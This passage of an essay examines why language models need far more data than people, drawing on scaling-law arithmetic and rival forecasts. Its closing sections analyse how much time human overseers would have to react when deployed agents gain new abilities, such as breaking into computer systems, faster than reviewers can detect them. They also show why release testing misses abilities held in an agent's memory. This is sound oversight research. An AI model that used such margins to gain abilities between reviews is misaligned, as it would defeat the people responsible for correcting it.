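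Files like Frieder's ease the first two problems by keeping a short account outside the input. The approach of Alexis Fox and colleagues, which won first place for papers in this year's ARC Prize, goes further. It stores all the model's observations and actions, and the model searches that history with code. But written notes suit some skills better than others. A rule like "The orange squares vanish on contact" fits on one line, whereas people don't learn to ride a bicycle from notes, and the same may hold for skills that depend on fine distinctions or long practice.

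Lasting skills of that kind presumably have to go into the weights, and Patel's objection is stronger for them. Gou and colleagues' method partly answers it. One copy of a model makes choices with the record, and another copy is trained to make the same choices without it. The method needed about a tenth as many attempts as standard reinforcement learning, and the model still did much better.

In the formula's terms, this moves experience from the new samples to the shared ones. An agent makes the attempts once, and every copy of the trained model then benefits. It also suggests that much of the inefficiency Patel complains about comes from the way developers usually write new skills into weights, since the same model could learn far more from the same attempts by processing them as text. But retaining practised tasks is much less than learning a trade, and the method can only copy what the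 model learns in context. If a model can't pick up a skill from a record of its attempts, the second copy has nothing to imitate, and the developer must go back to collecting examples in bulk.

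## Explanations of the gap that remains

Prior knowledge helps explain how a pretrained agent can work out a new game in a few hundred moves, but its developer first had to train it on tens of trillions of tokens. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had 100,000 times as much language. Counting everything the senses take in, the essay puts the person at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which still leaves a ratio of between 200 and 2,000 to 1. (The case of blind people is a reason not to rely on the lower figure.)

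### Many more connections

The brain has 100 trillion synapses, about 20 times the number of parameters in the largest models. Larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance, so if a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain should need less experience. An animal can't lengthen its childhood much, but it can grow more connections if it eats enough to support them, so natural selection would favor a very large network trained on little data. A developer can buy both size and data, and does best by balancing them.

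A formula for a language model's loss shows how much data a larger model can save. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and its loss on the next one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens.

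In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, in the study that produced the model Chinchilla. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third is the penalty for too little data.

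Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data gives a lower loss for the same computation. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less data. The size penalty shrinks by α per cent of itself and the data penalty grows by β per cent of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. With unlimited parameters the size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to fill the whole amount without raising the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough,

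B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give an 8.5-fold saving. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the study's data from its charts and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, gives a 7.1-fold saving.

| Change to the model | Data saved, published fit | Data saved, corrected fit |
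|---|---|---|
| 20 times the parameters, starting from a compute-optimal model | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Unlimited parameters, starting from a compute-optimal model | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| Unlimited parameters, starting from a model trained on 100 times the optimal data | 140-fold | 180-fold |

The essay rounds the saving from about sevenfold to tenfold and concludes that people must be on a different curve. If the gap is 100,000 to 1, a sevenfold saving still leaves 14,000 to 1. How a synapse compares with a parameter hardly affects this, because the calculation already allows for unlimited size. Even if every synapse were worth 1,000 parameters, the brain would save at most about sevenfold.

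The weaker premise is that today's models are compute-optimal. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers overtrain their largest models by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla's optimum, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. If that means 100 times the optimal number of tokens, most of the data mainly made up for the model's small size. If r is the degree of overtraining, the saving becomes (1 + (β/α) · r^β)^(1/β), which is the table's last row. A 180-fold saving would account for nearly all of a 200-to-1 gap, but very little of a 100,000-to-1 gap.

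Self-driving cars may be the best example of network size explaining the gap. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The human brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. A network that small needs a great deal of data to drive reliably, and beyond some point more data stops helping.

The formula is also being applied far outside the range it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so a person's 200 million words are 25 times below the smallest amount they tried. Taken literally, the corrected fit gives an infinitely large network trained on 200 million tokens a loss of 3.7, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla. The formula also adds separate penalties for limited network size and limited data, so it cannot represent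 a bigger network learning more from each token. Different constants could change the nature of the result, although the essay holds that they would not. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000-fold. Nobody has fitted an exponent that small for this kind of training, so size looks like a real but partial explanation.

### A method nobody has built

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses a kind of model-based learning that nobody has yet built. He accepts that comparing a teenager's driving practice with Waymo's mileage is unfair, because the teenager also has years of earlier experience. He therefore imagines giving any existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of moving around virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He is confident that it would not become a human-level driver.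 He argues that if any known algorithm could do this, somebody would have done it, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

He adds that brains keep learning throughout life, and that the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the network design behind language models. He guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does and only a little on sample counts.

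The weak premise is that nobody has done it because nobody knows how. It might instead be too expensive, or the resulting network might be too big for a car. Byrnes rejects both possibilities, but nobody has run the experiment.

A critic of his view argued in June 2026 that known methods would close most of the gap but use more computation. Agents such as DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 already practise or plan inside a learned world model. Language models do much of their later training without one. The model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. If the model could also predict the results of its actions and practise on those predictions, it would learn more from each real attempt, but each attempt would take more computation to process.

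The critic gave a roughly 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied real driving, could learn to drive as well as a person. That model would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current car computer has. The Atari results fit this argument fairly well, because counting BBF's replays greatly reduces its advantage over DQN.

The critic also relies on the weak premise that methods that work in one game will work in a world as large as ours. Nobody has shown a learned world model broad enough to train a general language model inside. Today's world models also mostly predict one small step at a time, whereas people plan in large pieces, such as "drive to the shop", and work out the steering as they go. The critic agreed that some ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model that generalizes to new situations. The two sides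 mostly disagree about how much is missing and whether supplying it would save computation as well as data.

A better rule for updating the weights seems a less likely explanation for the gap. The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the method for calculating how to change each weight in a network, but the biologically inspired alternatives researchers have tried do worse on large models. Adam, an optimiser from 2014, was still widely used a decade later, despite many attempts to replace it.

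### Text was cheap

Another explanation is that developers didn't learn to train models on less text because they had no need to. The internet always had more, and processing a new page takes as much compute as reprocessing an old one. If so, there should still be simple ways to reduce the amount of data needed, and researchers have found several.

The simplest explanation is repetition. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text, but the benefit of further repetition fades. Patel and Han note that training dozens of times on a heavily filtered collection works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

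Training on synthetic text can work better than repeating the same data. In 2025 Yang and colleagues searched a training collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects, and trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other. To do this, the model has to work out what the first document is about and express the same idea differently. They then had it write new documents from the existing ones and mixed these into the training text. Models of three and six billion parameters trained this way, on up to a trillion tokens, beat models that only repeated the data. At best, they got about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much unique text. The method needs extra computation to search for pairs, train the writer and write the documents.

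Some of the preparation can happen without real text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Each sequence had its own random rule, so the network could predict what came next only by inferring the rule from what it had seen. They kept sequences of moderate complexity, measured by how much a file-compression program could shrink them. After 160 million tokens of this, the network learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random weights, and its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was up to 6% lower. This worked better than first training on ten times as many tokens of real web text.

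Choosing text more carefully helps too. Patel and Han trained small models using each year's published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score on question-answering tests 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better designs. For a model of fixed size, 12 times less computation means 12 times fewer tokens, not counting the text that the filters threw away. They suspect that the gain is smaller for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

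These gains are far short of 100,000-fold, and there is no reason to expect them all to multiply. The explanation also fits poorly where data is expensive. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on experts who write examples and marking guides for one skill at a time. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. In robotics, millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended work, though a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Developers who spend this much on data would surely use less of it if they knew how.

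### OpenAI's loss record

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether the largest models were getting better at learning from text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to encourage shared safety limits. The models all predicted the same test text, which came from OpenAI's own code and was not in their training data.

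overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to giving it 47%.

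Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on how one fits the lines, and the Swedish news report Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

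The record plots loss against date, so it can't show how much a model learned from each token. Loss falls when a developer uses a bigger model, more text, a higher proportion of code, better text or a better method, and only the last two clearly count as learning more per token. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation. For sample efficiency, a plot against the number of tokens would be more useful.

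The Chinchilla formula makes the speed-up surprising. Under the corrected fit, ten times as much data cuts the data penalty to 43% of its previous value, so each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less. For the loss to fall faster, OpenAI must have increased its models' size and data much faster than before, or improved its text or methods.

Both may have happened at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) interprets the bend in the curve as OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years' worth of ordinary research all at once. This fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anthropic's loss also seems to have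 fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's view that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

Part of the bend could be an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. That would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test text is small.

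The loss also excludes everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which released Anthropic's own loss curve, stresses that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Among models with downloadable weights, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does for the best such models overall. Developers collect examples one skill at a time in that later stage, so they could cut the number of attempts a model needs for each new skill by a factor of ten without changing its pretraining loss.

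## What better data efficiency would mean for forecasts

If developers cut the number of attempts a model needs to learn each new skill by a factor of ten or a thousand, agents would probably take over more kinds of work sooner. How much sooner depends on whether a shortage of samples limits them now, and forecasters disagree about that. They also have to decide what to count as experience, and in the best-known forecast of the early 2020s that choice could move a predicted date by decades.

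### Evolution as a yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide to work out several reference points, called biological anchors.

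One anchor counts the computation in a single lifetime of learning. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the 10⁹ seconds from birth to age 32. Another anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. The research group Epoch AI explains that Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, which gives roughly 10⁴¹ operations. The second total is about 10¹⁷ times larger because it includes evolution.

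Cotra did not use the lifetime figure as it stood. Engineers' first versions of a thing are usually less efficient than nature's, and a total that low implied that a project the size of AlphaStar might already have produced transformative AI. The median for this anchor therefore went up to 10²⁸. (Epoch AI's account starts from 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁴, but arrives at the same median.)

To turn these totals into dates, one needs a growth rate for effective compute, which is the computation a developer can afford multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The largest training run in 2020, for GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations. With steady growth from there, developers reach the anchors in these years:

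| Growth in effective compute | Lifetime anchor (10²⁸) | Evolution anchor (10⁴¹) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, roughly what Cotra assumed | 2029 | 2052 |
| 10.7-fold a year, Epoch AI's later figure | 2025 | 2037 |

Counting evolution delays the date by 23 years at the slower rate and by about 13 at the faster one. These are simple extrapolations, whereas Cotra's model let spending and algorithmic progress level off.

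The full report depended much less on evolution. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%, while 65% went to three anchors based on how much data it would take to train a network that needs about as much computation to run as the brain. That depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. It could be one second of experience or a billion seconds. The median estimates range from 10³² operations for short horizons to 10³⁷ for long ones, and Cotra named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. It is in effect the size of one sample, which also complicates every comparison between animals and networks.

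Cotra's median date was about 2050, with a probability of about 8% before 2030. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms made training about 30% more efficient each year. The later estimate was 200%. The assumption came mainly from a study of image classifiers reaching a fixed and fairly easy score, and Cotra had written that this part of the model got the least attention. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, and the median came out at 2030.

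Critics at the time had mostly focused on other issues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted all the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, chiefly the falling price of computation, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. The retrospective finds that keeping only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. How to count evolution is therefore important for anyone who relies on a single anchor, but in Cotra's average it mattered far less than how quickly researchers learned to get more out of each operation.

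### How long a new skill takes

An agent that learns after deployment faces a different limit. It has to gather experience in the world, which takes time however much computation its developer owns. A simple model gives the time:

time to competence = samples needed × time per sample ÷ number of copies that share experience

If a skill takes a million one-minute attempts to learn, one machine working day and night needs about 1.9 years. A thousand machines that pool everything they learn need a thousand minutes, or about 17 hours. A single machine also needs about 17 hours if a better algorithm cuts the number of attempts to a thousand.

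A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency shortens the elapsed training time by as much as running a thousand copies does. Better sample efficiency may therefore save little time for a company with a large fleet and a great deal for a company with one robot. But the thousand machines still use 1.9 years of machine time in total, with all the wear, supervision and breakage that involves, while the efficient learner uses 17 hours.

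Copies already explain how AlphaStar became a StarCraft grandmaster so quickly. Its league of agents did an estimated 13,300 years of self-play in 44 days, about 110,000 times real time. The estimate is based on the number of learners and how fast each one processed steps. DeepMind could both run more copies and cut the time per sample because the game runs on a computer. A robot that washes dishes can't work 100 times faster, because it is limited by how fast the water runs.

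### Copies that share imperfectly

The division by the number of copies assumes that every copy's experience is new and reaches all the others. Neither is guaranteed.

A thousand robots in similar kitchens make many of the same mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for samples that overlap in this way. If any two copies' attempts have a correlation of ρ, then N copies are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

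independent ones. The formula is for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to learning a skill. With a thousand copies and a correlation of just 0.01, the fleet is worth 91 independent machines, and the million-attempt skill takes about a week instead of 17 hours. Going from a thousand copies to a million would save less than a day, because the fleet can never be worth more than 100. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency would still cut the week to about 18 hours. Past a certain fleet size, better learning is the only way to go faster, apart from sending the copies to more varied places.

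Learning also takes longer if the copies belong to separate firms that don't share data. If the thousand copies are split evenly among 50 firms, each group of 20 has to make the full million attempts itself, which takes about five weeks.

The last obstacle is getting the experience into the weights. In a September interview, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a platform for training models, said that a model which receives hundreds of small updates for one firm or task starts to lose general abilities. This happens both when developers train it on examples and when they train it to imitate a better-informed copy. Reinforcement learning disturbs the weights much less, so it also adds little new knowledge. Some of these details come from *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese report on the conversation.

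Developers partly avoid the problem by checking each update before they release it. O'Neill gave the example of Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor. Every five hours, its developers test the current version on internal benchmarks, deploy it if it has improved, and discard it otherwise. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers go back and train a new base. All three expect the interval between releases to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours. Until it does, the time to competence should also include the delay before other copies can use what one copy discovers.

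### When the result takes months

For some skills, the attempt is short but the result comes late. A doctor finds out after six months whether a treatment worked, and a manager may need a year to judge a new hire. An agent can start other attempts while it waits, so a thousand attempts with six-month results need not take 500 years. If it can make all thousand at once, it has the results after six months.

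Usually it can't plan them all in advance, because what it should try next depends on what happened last time. The limit is then

time to competence ≥ rounds of learning × wait for a result

If the skill takes ten rounds, the agent needs at least five years, and running more copies of the agent cannot shorten that. Better sample efficiency can shorten it if the agent learns more from each round and so needs fewer rounds. With two rounds, the minimum falls to one year. The number of attempts per round is also limited, since a hospital has only so many patients with a given disease.

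When results are slow, people use early signs, such as a blood test result, instead of waiting to see whether patients survive, and agents could do the same. But someone first has to learn that the early sign predicts the real outcome, which means waiting for that outcome at least once.

### Whether efficiency costs computation

These two formulas show what a gain in sample efficiency would do. Forecasters disagree about whether such a gain is coming, who would find it and what it would cost.

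Byrnes expects human-level AI to emerge suddenly on modest hardware. If a single gaming graphics card is enough to train it, millions of homes already have the hardware, and there would be little warning between the discovery of the right algorithm and its widespread use.

The guess about hardware is the weakest part of this forecast. One commenter objected that a brain-sized network would not fit on such a card, and that training might take years or decades even if it did. The time-to-competence formula also implies that training could take years, because a single learner that runs at human speed and needs as much experience as a child takes as long as a child does. A sudden rise would require a learner that needs fewer samples than people do, or many copies that pool what they learn.

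Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, also thinks that current methods lack something fundamental, and concludes that human-level AI is not close because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Byrnes sees no contradiction between the two views. Knowing that an idea is missing gives little basis for predicting a date, since someone might find it next month or in 30 years. Once found, it could spread quickly. The same commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning on checkable answers became a central part of training for every leading model within 2025.

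The June 2026 reply to Byrnes predicts that most gains in data efficiency will require more computation. A few methods, such as pretraining on cellular automata, save both data and computation, but the reply predicts that such gains will run out. It estimates that training a human-level system will take at least about 1,000 times the computation that the best gaming card can do.

Atari results so far support the reply, since most of BBF's advantage over DQN comes from replaying each step more often. But this evidence covers only methods researchers have tried, and Byrnes thinks the important one is not among them.

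The reply also argues that models could take over jobs quickly even if they stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people forever, because a second copy of a trained model costs only the computation to run it. People would keep work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model, and work for which collecting the data costs more than the wages it would save.

### Whether automated researchers could find a better learner

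*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI will solve the problem of its poor data efficiency itself. In its forecast, developers first automate AI research by supplying enormous amounts of data about it. The automated researchers then improve AI software very quickly inside data centres, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, and produce a learner at least as sample-efficient as a person. Finally, that learner learns the rest of the economy's jobs.

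Forethought accepts that automated researchers will begin with poor sample efficiency, which will slow them down. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and one paper won't be enough for a model that needs millions of examples. Once models surpass human experts, developers will also have no one better for them to learn from, so the models will have to produce training data better than anything people have made. Forethought would be surprised if these two problems together more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

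Forecasts also depend on whether a learner designed on digital tasks would work in a kitchen or a factory. Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well, although trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Engineers built the transformer for text, then found that it also handled images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it for string theory. AI companies could also measure transfer during development, for example by designing a method on mathematics and code and testing it on accounting software that played no part in its development.

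These examples show that a learning algorithm can work in a new domain, but a forecast about sample counts also depends on the algorithm being sample-efficient there. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games to learn chess and had to be trained separately for Go. EfficientZero V2 is among the most sample-efficient agents on Atari, yet on the grid games where players have to discover the rules, its results were about as far from human results as Double DQN's. Forethought's test across very different digital tasks would detect this kind of failure, but nobody has yet reported a method that passes it.

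Forethought expects data collection to take months once AI can learn efficiently. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. Ten years is enough for a person to become good at a job, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would have 30 times the experience it needed. An AI that learned 100 times less efficiently would need 1,000 years of experience, which the same people could record in a year. For common jobs, closing that hundredfold gap in sample efficiency would save less than a year. It matters much more for a job that only one person in a company does, where the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

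Firms may refuse to share such recordings because an AI trained on them could serve competitors. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay more than the secrets are worth to the firm, or train a private copy that works only for that firm. A private copy protects the firm but divides the fleet, as in the example of the 50 firms. Allowing for all this, Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

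### Whether practice in the world can be skipped

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a data centre could not produce a generally superintelligent AI on its own. Reed reasons that getting good at most things takes practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but it has almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

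Reed thinks that even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulation doesn't help either, in Reed's view, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether the simulation was right. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming. For anything sold in a market, the data depends on the choices of millions of customers, which nobody can record before the product exists. An AI might design a better algorithm for learning on the job, but Reed doubts that it could tell the algorithm was better without testing it on a varied set of real problems.

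The first step is the most doubtful. People often do well in a job they have never done, because they have done related ones and learn quickly once they start. The strongest models now work out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people do, though these games give immediate feedback and their rules never change. The argument about missing data is much stronger for an AI that never leaves the data centre than for one that can learn quickly outside it.

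Reed and Forethought both think that an AI must get data from the world before it can do most jobs, but they disagree about whether it can learn efficiently before it is deployed. Forethought expects the number of samples in the formula to fall sharply before deployment, and the data gathering to come last and take months. Reed thinks that an efficient learner can't come first, so the number of samples would stay high until AI has been deployed, and progress would follow AI's slow spread through the economy, trade by trade.

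When Patel asked why an explosion of superintelligence might not have happened by 2036, Millidge gave a similar reason, that AI might excel on every benchmark and still face a lasting gap between simulation and reality.

### Whether automation needs efficient learners at all

Patel's position has changed more than anyone else's in this debate. Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, complained that developers who really were close to a human-like learner would not be building up skills one by one. In June 2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI* still described models as extremely inefficient, but argued that this need not stop automation, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. No employer would train a person who had to read all the code on the internet first, because a person can only do one job at a time.

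The essay limited this to common tasks. Patel thought developers planned to handle jobs that bring up something unfamiliar every day by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) shortened the forecast from "at least the better part of a decade" to superintelligence by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI had solved hundreds of hard problems in mathematics, and Patel thinks AI research is similar, because a researcher can quickly check whether a change improves training. After three months inside Anthropic, METR had also concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. For these reasons, which have little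 to do with sample efficiency, Patel now expects the automated researchers much sooner and leaves data efficiency for them to fix.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered with measures that would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Patel thinks people's speed at learning new games is one of the main remaining differences between them and AI. For small grid games, this claim is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, but it may well be true of large commercial games.

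In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil mainly doubts that automated AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from the world could keep speeding up their own progress for long. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts, puts the same chance above 50% and expects data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated.

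Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on language models, takes a position between them. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he forecasts that models will soon be superhuman at engineering, which will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". A model could then do most of an AI company's programming and still learn as inefficiently as before.

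### What would tell the forecasts apart

Another record on a fast simulated task would do little to show which of these forecasts is right, because all of them are consistent with it. When an attempt takes milliseconds and a developer can run 100,000 at once, even a learner that needs a very large number of attempts finishes quickly. The forecasts differ on tasks where attempts are slow or expensive, or where nobody has collected data yet.

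| Forecast | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Byrnes: a sudden rise from modest hardware | A small team trains a system from scratch on a few graphics cards, and it learns many unrelated physical skills with about as much practice as a person |
| The June 2026 reply: gains paid for in computation | Robots need fewer real hours per skill each time developers spend more computation on each hour, and lose the gain when computation stays fixed |
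| Forethought: automated research finds the learner | A method developed entirely on digital tasks learns a trade such as laboratory work from a trainee's amount of practice, at the first attempt |
| Reed: practice can't be skipped | Such methods keep failing outside the data centre, and skill in each trade rises only after wide use there |
| Patel in June: inefficiency is affordable | AI takes over common office work while the number of examples per new skill stays about the same |
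| Erdil: a longer wait | AI does most AI research, but progress slows unless companies add chips or new data from the world |

Several of these views could be true together. Patel's June argument is compatible with all the others for common tasks, and the learner that Forethought's automated researchers find could be one that needs a lot of computation.

Some of the tests already exist. The 863 hours of children's video that Lin and colleagues released is a good one, because a developer can't collect more of it by running a simulator faster. Erdil's two predictions for 2027 are AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The games are digital and easy to repeat, so success there would be little evidence about slow domains. Laundry is a better test, but a company could also succeed at it by paying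 people for millions of demonstrations. A laundry result would be evidence about data efficiency only if the company also reported the hours of real practice behind it, including hours from other robots.

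## How long oversight would have to react

Whenever agents begin to learn well in use, their overseers will face abilities that did not exist at release. An agent might, for example, become good at breaking into computer systems while working on something else. The reaction margin is the time the agent takes to gain such an ability, minus the time people take to notice, decide what to do and act:

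reaction margin = learning time − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

If the margin is positive, people can step in before the agent gains the ability. If it is negative, its size is how long the agent has the ability before anyone has dealt with it.

Better data efficiency shortens the time an agent takes to learn, but not the time reviewers take to respond. In the time-to-competence model, the skill that needs a million one-minute attempts takes one machine 694 days of practice. If reviewers check the agent once a month, need a week to decide and then two days to act, the response takes up to 39 days, because learning can start just after a review and go unseen for 30 days.

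| Gain in data efficiency | Learning time | Reaction margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 694 days | 655 days |
| 10-fold | 69 days | 30 days |
| 18-fold | 39 days | About zero |
| 100-fold | 7 days | −32 days |
| 1,000-fold | 17 hours | −38 days |

An 18-fold gain would use up the margin, and BBF needed 500 times fewer environment steps than DQN. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers notice the learning at the first review after it starts. A slow learner is only 4% of the way to the skill by then and may look unchanged, but the reviewers get 22 more chances to notice. The learner that needs 17 hours will start and finish between two reviews about 98% of the time.

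Even with daily reviews, the response still takes ten days, nearly all of it spent on deciding and acting. To stay ahead of an agent that learns in 17 hours, overseers would have to notice, decide and act within that time. To do this, most organisations would need software that watches the agent and carries out decisions people made beforehand.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers test a model before release and treat the results as valid until they change the model. This is reasonable if the system in use is the one they tested. Fixed weights don't guarantee this, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its input, which can include notes and records from earlier work.

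The difference can be very large. In the programming experiment by Gou and colleagues, the model that solved 5.3% of the tasks unaided solved 76.4% with the record of its earlier attempts in its input, using the same weights. A release test without the record would have missed nearly all of that ability. (The record came from attempts at the same tasks, and the researchers had kept the successful ones, so much of the gain may be recall.)

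Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, made recall less of a worry by writing 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row, and in half of the games the characters or layout changed between rounds while the rules stayed the same. They measured the learning gain, the average score over the last two or three rounds minus the average over the first two or three.

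Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points over the rounds when it had no information from earlier rounds and 16.9 when it had their full logs. Its average score over all rounds was 31.9 without the logs and 48.0 with them. Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 points without logs and gained 11.4 with them. A developer who tested either model with an empty memory would have measured roughly what it could do at the start.

Testing with a full memory is better but still incomplete, because the developer has to choose what to put in it. After a few months of use, a thousand copies with separate memories are a thousand somewhat different systems, and the developer has tested none of them.

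### What each kind of learning leaves behind

How quickly people can notice a new ability depends partly on where the agent keeps what it has learned.

| Learning | Where it is kept | What overseers can inspect |
|---|---|---|
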